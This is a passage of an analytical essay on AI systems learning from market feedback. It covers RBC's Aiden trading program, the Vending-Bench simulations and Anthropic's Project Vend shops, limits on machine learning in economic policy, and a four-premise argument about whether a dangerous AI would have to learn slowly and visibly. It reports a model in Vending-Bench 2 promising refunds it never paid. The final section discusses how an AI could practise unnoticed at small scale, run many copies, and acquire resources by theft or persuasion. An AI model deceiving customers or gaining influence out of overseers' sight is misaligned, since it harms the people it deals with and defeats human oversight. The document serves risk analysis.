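The benchmark also hides part of the trader's own impact. If an order pushes up the price for everyone, the benchmark rises too, and a trader who made every purchase that day would match it exactly. In November 2022, RBC announced a second version, Aiden Arrival, which compares the prices paid with the price when the order begins (RBC Capital Markets, 2022). The difference includes the trader's impact, but also all the market movement since then.

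Aiden learned this in a simulated market rather than by trial and error with clients' money. RBC Borealis says live training would take years and an untrained program would trade badly in the meantime. The researchers built the simulation from historical data and sped up training by having several learning programs compete in it. The errors in simulated market impact described earlier could therefore have affected Aiden, although RBC could correct for them using its own records of real orders.

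It seems well established that Aiden is in commercial use. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes it as already in use for trading shares and reports plans to extend it to currencies and interest rates. The claims about how well it performs come from the bank itself. An RBC executive told Markets Media that Aiden recognised the sudden market changes during the COVID-19 pandemic and maintained its performance, but gave no figures for others to check. Verdict, another trade publication, reports better results for clients, also without figures.

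RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* says that Aiden learns from its experience in the market and adjusts in real time. A trained network can adjust in real time without learning, by applying the same fixed rule to new inputs. Aiden learns from live markets only if live results also change that rule, and RBC does not explain whether they do.

### A vending machine in a simulator and in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business that Backlund and Petersson described in a 2025 paper. A language model starts with $500, pays $2 a day to keep the machine in place, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. Simulated customers buy according to formulas based on price, weather and day of the week.

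Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, though one run ended below $500. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. Some runs never recovered after a model misread a delivery date and treated the business as having failed.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then ran Project Vend, in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model was good at finding unusual products that staff asked for, but the shop lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts, which the customers in the first Vending-Bench could not do.

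In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. They had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a procedure that made them check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less because it approved most requests for leniency. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* still persuaded a version in their newsroom to give away its inventory.

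The shops clearly improved, but the model, the tools and the procedures all changed between the phases, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People also did much of the learning, by watching the first shop fail and redesigning the second.

Andon Labs also released a harder simulator, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It has suppliers who overcharge, deliveries that arrive late and customers who want refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished the simulated year with an average of $5,478, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 earned some of its money by promising refunds and not paying them. In a real office, the profit from doing this would depend on how the cheated customers respond, which a simulator's designer has to guess. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do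 much better both in the simulator and in real offices.

### Why governments have fewer chances to learn

A central bank has fewer chances to experiment than a shop that can change its prices every week, because it has only one economy. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2020) argues, for three reasons, that machine learning will help with parts of economic policy but cannot take it over.

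The first is a lack of data. He cites a rule of thumb that a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled examples, or perhaps 100,000 with careful design. Reliable US figures for output, consumption and investment covered only 292 quarters from 1947 to 2019, and economists often discard those before the 1980s because the economy has changed so much. At four quarters a year, collecting even 100,000 examples would take 25,000 years.

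Of the three arguments, this one has weakened the most. The rule of thumb applies to a network trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal from text about other countries and periods. But that text has no examples of a policy that has never been tried.

His second reason is the Lucas critique, which he illustrates with airline tickets. An airline can estimate from past sales how many passengers will pay for business class at each price. If it then changes the rules for free upgrades, some passengers will take a chance on an upgrade instead of paying, and the old estimate will be wrong. He argues that machine learning on the old data cannot reveal the size of the change, and that the airline needs an economic model with structural parameters, such as passengers' dislike of risk, to predict it.

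The airline can experiment, and Fernández-Villaverde lists experimental data as an exception to his argument, along with the use of machine learning to estimate structural models. But an airline that kept changing its upgrade rules would annoy its customers, and a central bank can't set interest rates at random to see what happens.

Experiments can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. A coffee shop that moves its soft drinks nearer to the till can measure the extra sales without affecting national prices. If a government makes every shop move them away from the till, prices and diets may change across the country. A trial in which a few thousand children attend a new kind of school also can't show how teachers' pay or house prices would change if every child attended one. Fernández-Villaverde concludes that firms, and to some extent local governments, have more scope to learn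 by experiment than national governments.

His third reason is that much of the information a planner needs is scattered among people who have no incentive to reveal it. His university department could easily compute the best timetable if it knew which courses each professor was willing and able to teach. But a professor who admits they wouldn't mind a large new course will have to teach it for no extra pay, and a better algorithm would not make professors more honest about their preferences.

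Fernández-Villaverde considers this the most serious barrier, but it mainly concerns systems that would replace markets. An AI system that trades can use the prices that everyone else's trading produces, just as a human trader does. A small participant even has an advantage under his argument about experiments, because its actions change little beyond what it can measure.

### Would a dangerous AI have to learn slowly and in public?

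The evidence on feedback matters for Narayanan's claim, described in the first section, that AI now has to learn by doing. As an argument about risk, it can be put in four premises:

1. To gain dangerous influence, an AI system needs skill in dealing with markets and institutions.
2. It can acquire that skill only through feedback on its own actions.
3. Feedback from a simulation misleads an actor whose presence would change how others behave.
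4. Live feedback is slow, costly and visible to people who could intervene.

If all four hold, AI systems should become dangerous gradually, and people should have time to notice.

Premise 1 concerns influence, but a system can do harm without having any. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The funds that sold hastily in August 2007 damaged their competitors while losing money themselves. These cases are good evidence that a program can cause great damage without beating a market. But Knight's software harmed mainly Knight, and it could not have carried on for long. To have lasting control over resources, a system would need to keep getting them from people who would rather not hand them over. It might do this by theft or persuasion instead of trade, and its skill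 at trading would not show how good it was at either.

One objection to premise 2 is that general knowledge can replace practice. A language model's training data covers more negotiations and business failures than any person could experience. Vending-Bench gives this objection some support, since models made a profit without training in running a vending machine. But the real shop lost money at first, and the trading models in the previous section earned no reliable alpha despite having plenty of knowledge about markets. General knowledge seems to be enough for ordinary competence in a simple business. It is conjecture that much more of it would produce exceptional skill in a competitive one, although tests of stronger models may soon provide evidence.

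Premise 3 is too strong as stated. Some simulators are misleading. Nigmatulin and colleagues' models exaggerated market impact, and Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs stopped colluding when they faced a new rival. But the rule that Koster and colleagues trained on imitations of people won most votes from real people. In zero-sum games, a program can learn a strategy that is safe against any opponent. Adversarial training extends some of that safety to other settings, though so far the evidence comes from simulators. A simulator's error depends on the task and is likely to be largest where the actor is large and its methods are new.

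The time live feedback takes (premise 4) varies just as widely, from days for order execution to centuries for a tax reform. An AI system might shorten the wait for data by running many copies. A thousand copies in a thousand separate shops would collect as much sales data in four days as one shop does in ten years. That would average out luck, though less so for copies that trade in the same market, because they share much of the same luck. It would not make people respond any sooner. If customers take three months to lose trust in a dishonest shop, a thousand copies would still need three months to find out.

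Costs can also be low, because a learner can start with actions too small for anyone to react to. The calculation in the section on the Lucas critique is reasonable evidence for this, since it suggests that a competitor might need three years to notice a trader who adds 10 per cent to one day's volume each month. But a trial that provokes no reaction teaches the learner nothing about reactions. In the trading example, a trader who buys 2.5 units will earn 5 per unit if c is 1 and nothing if c is 3, while one who buys 0.25 units will earn 9.5 per unit if c is 1 and 9.0 if c is 3. The second difference is a tenth as large, so if chance affects each result by the same amount, the trader needs a hundred times as many trials to detect it. An AI system could therefore practise unnoticed on a small scale and still be unprepared for the response to a large action, which is the kind of action that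 matters most for dangerous influence.

It is harder to judge whether anyone would notice the practice. Competitors see mostly anonymous orders. Brokers and exchanges know whose account the orders come from, but they would have to be looking and recognise the activity as a problem. For now, many firms keep people in charge, although *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in one survey use generative AI in production. The human traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of agents going rogue. Firms set these limits themselves and could relax them under competitive pressure.

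People face the same limits as AI systems when learning from live markets and institutions. A politician has no simulator for a tax reform and sees the results of only a few, yet some politicians gain great power. Company founders often succeed in markets that are new to them. This is strong evidence that slow feedback does not prevent an actor from becoming influential, but weaker evidence about how fast that could happen. Successful people are a small and lucky selection from all those who tried, and most of them spent years building up money, allies and a reputation where others could see them. Concluding that an AI system would become influential much faster requires assuming that it can learn more from each result than people do, or pass on what one copy learns to all the others. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither has yet been tested where other people also have time to learn.
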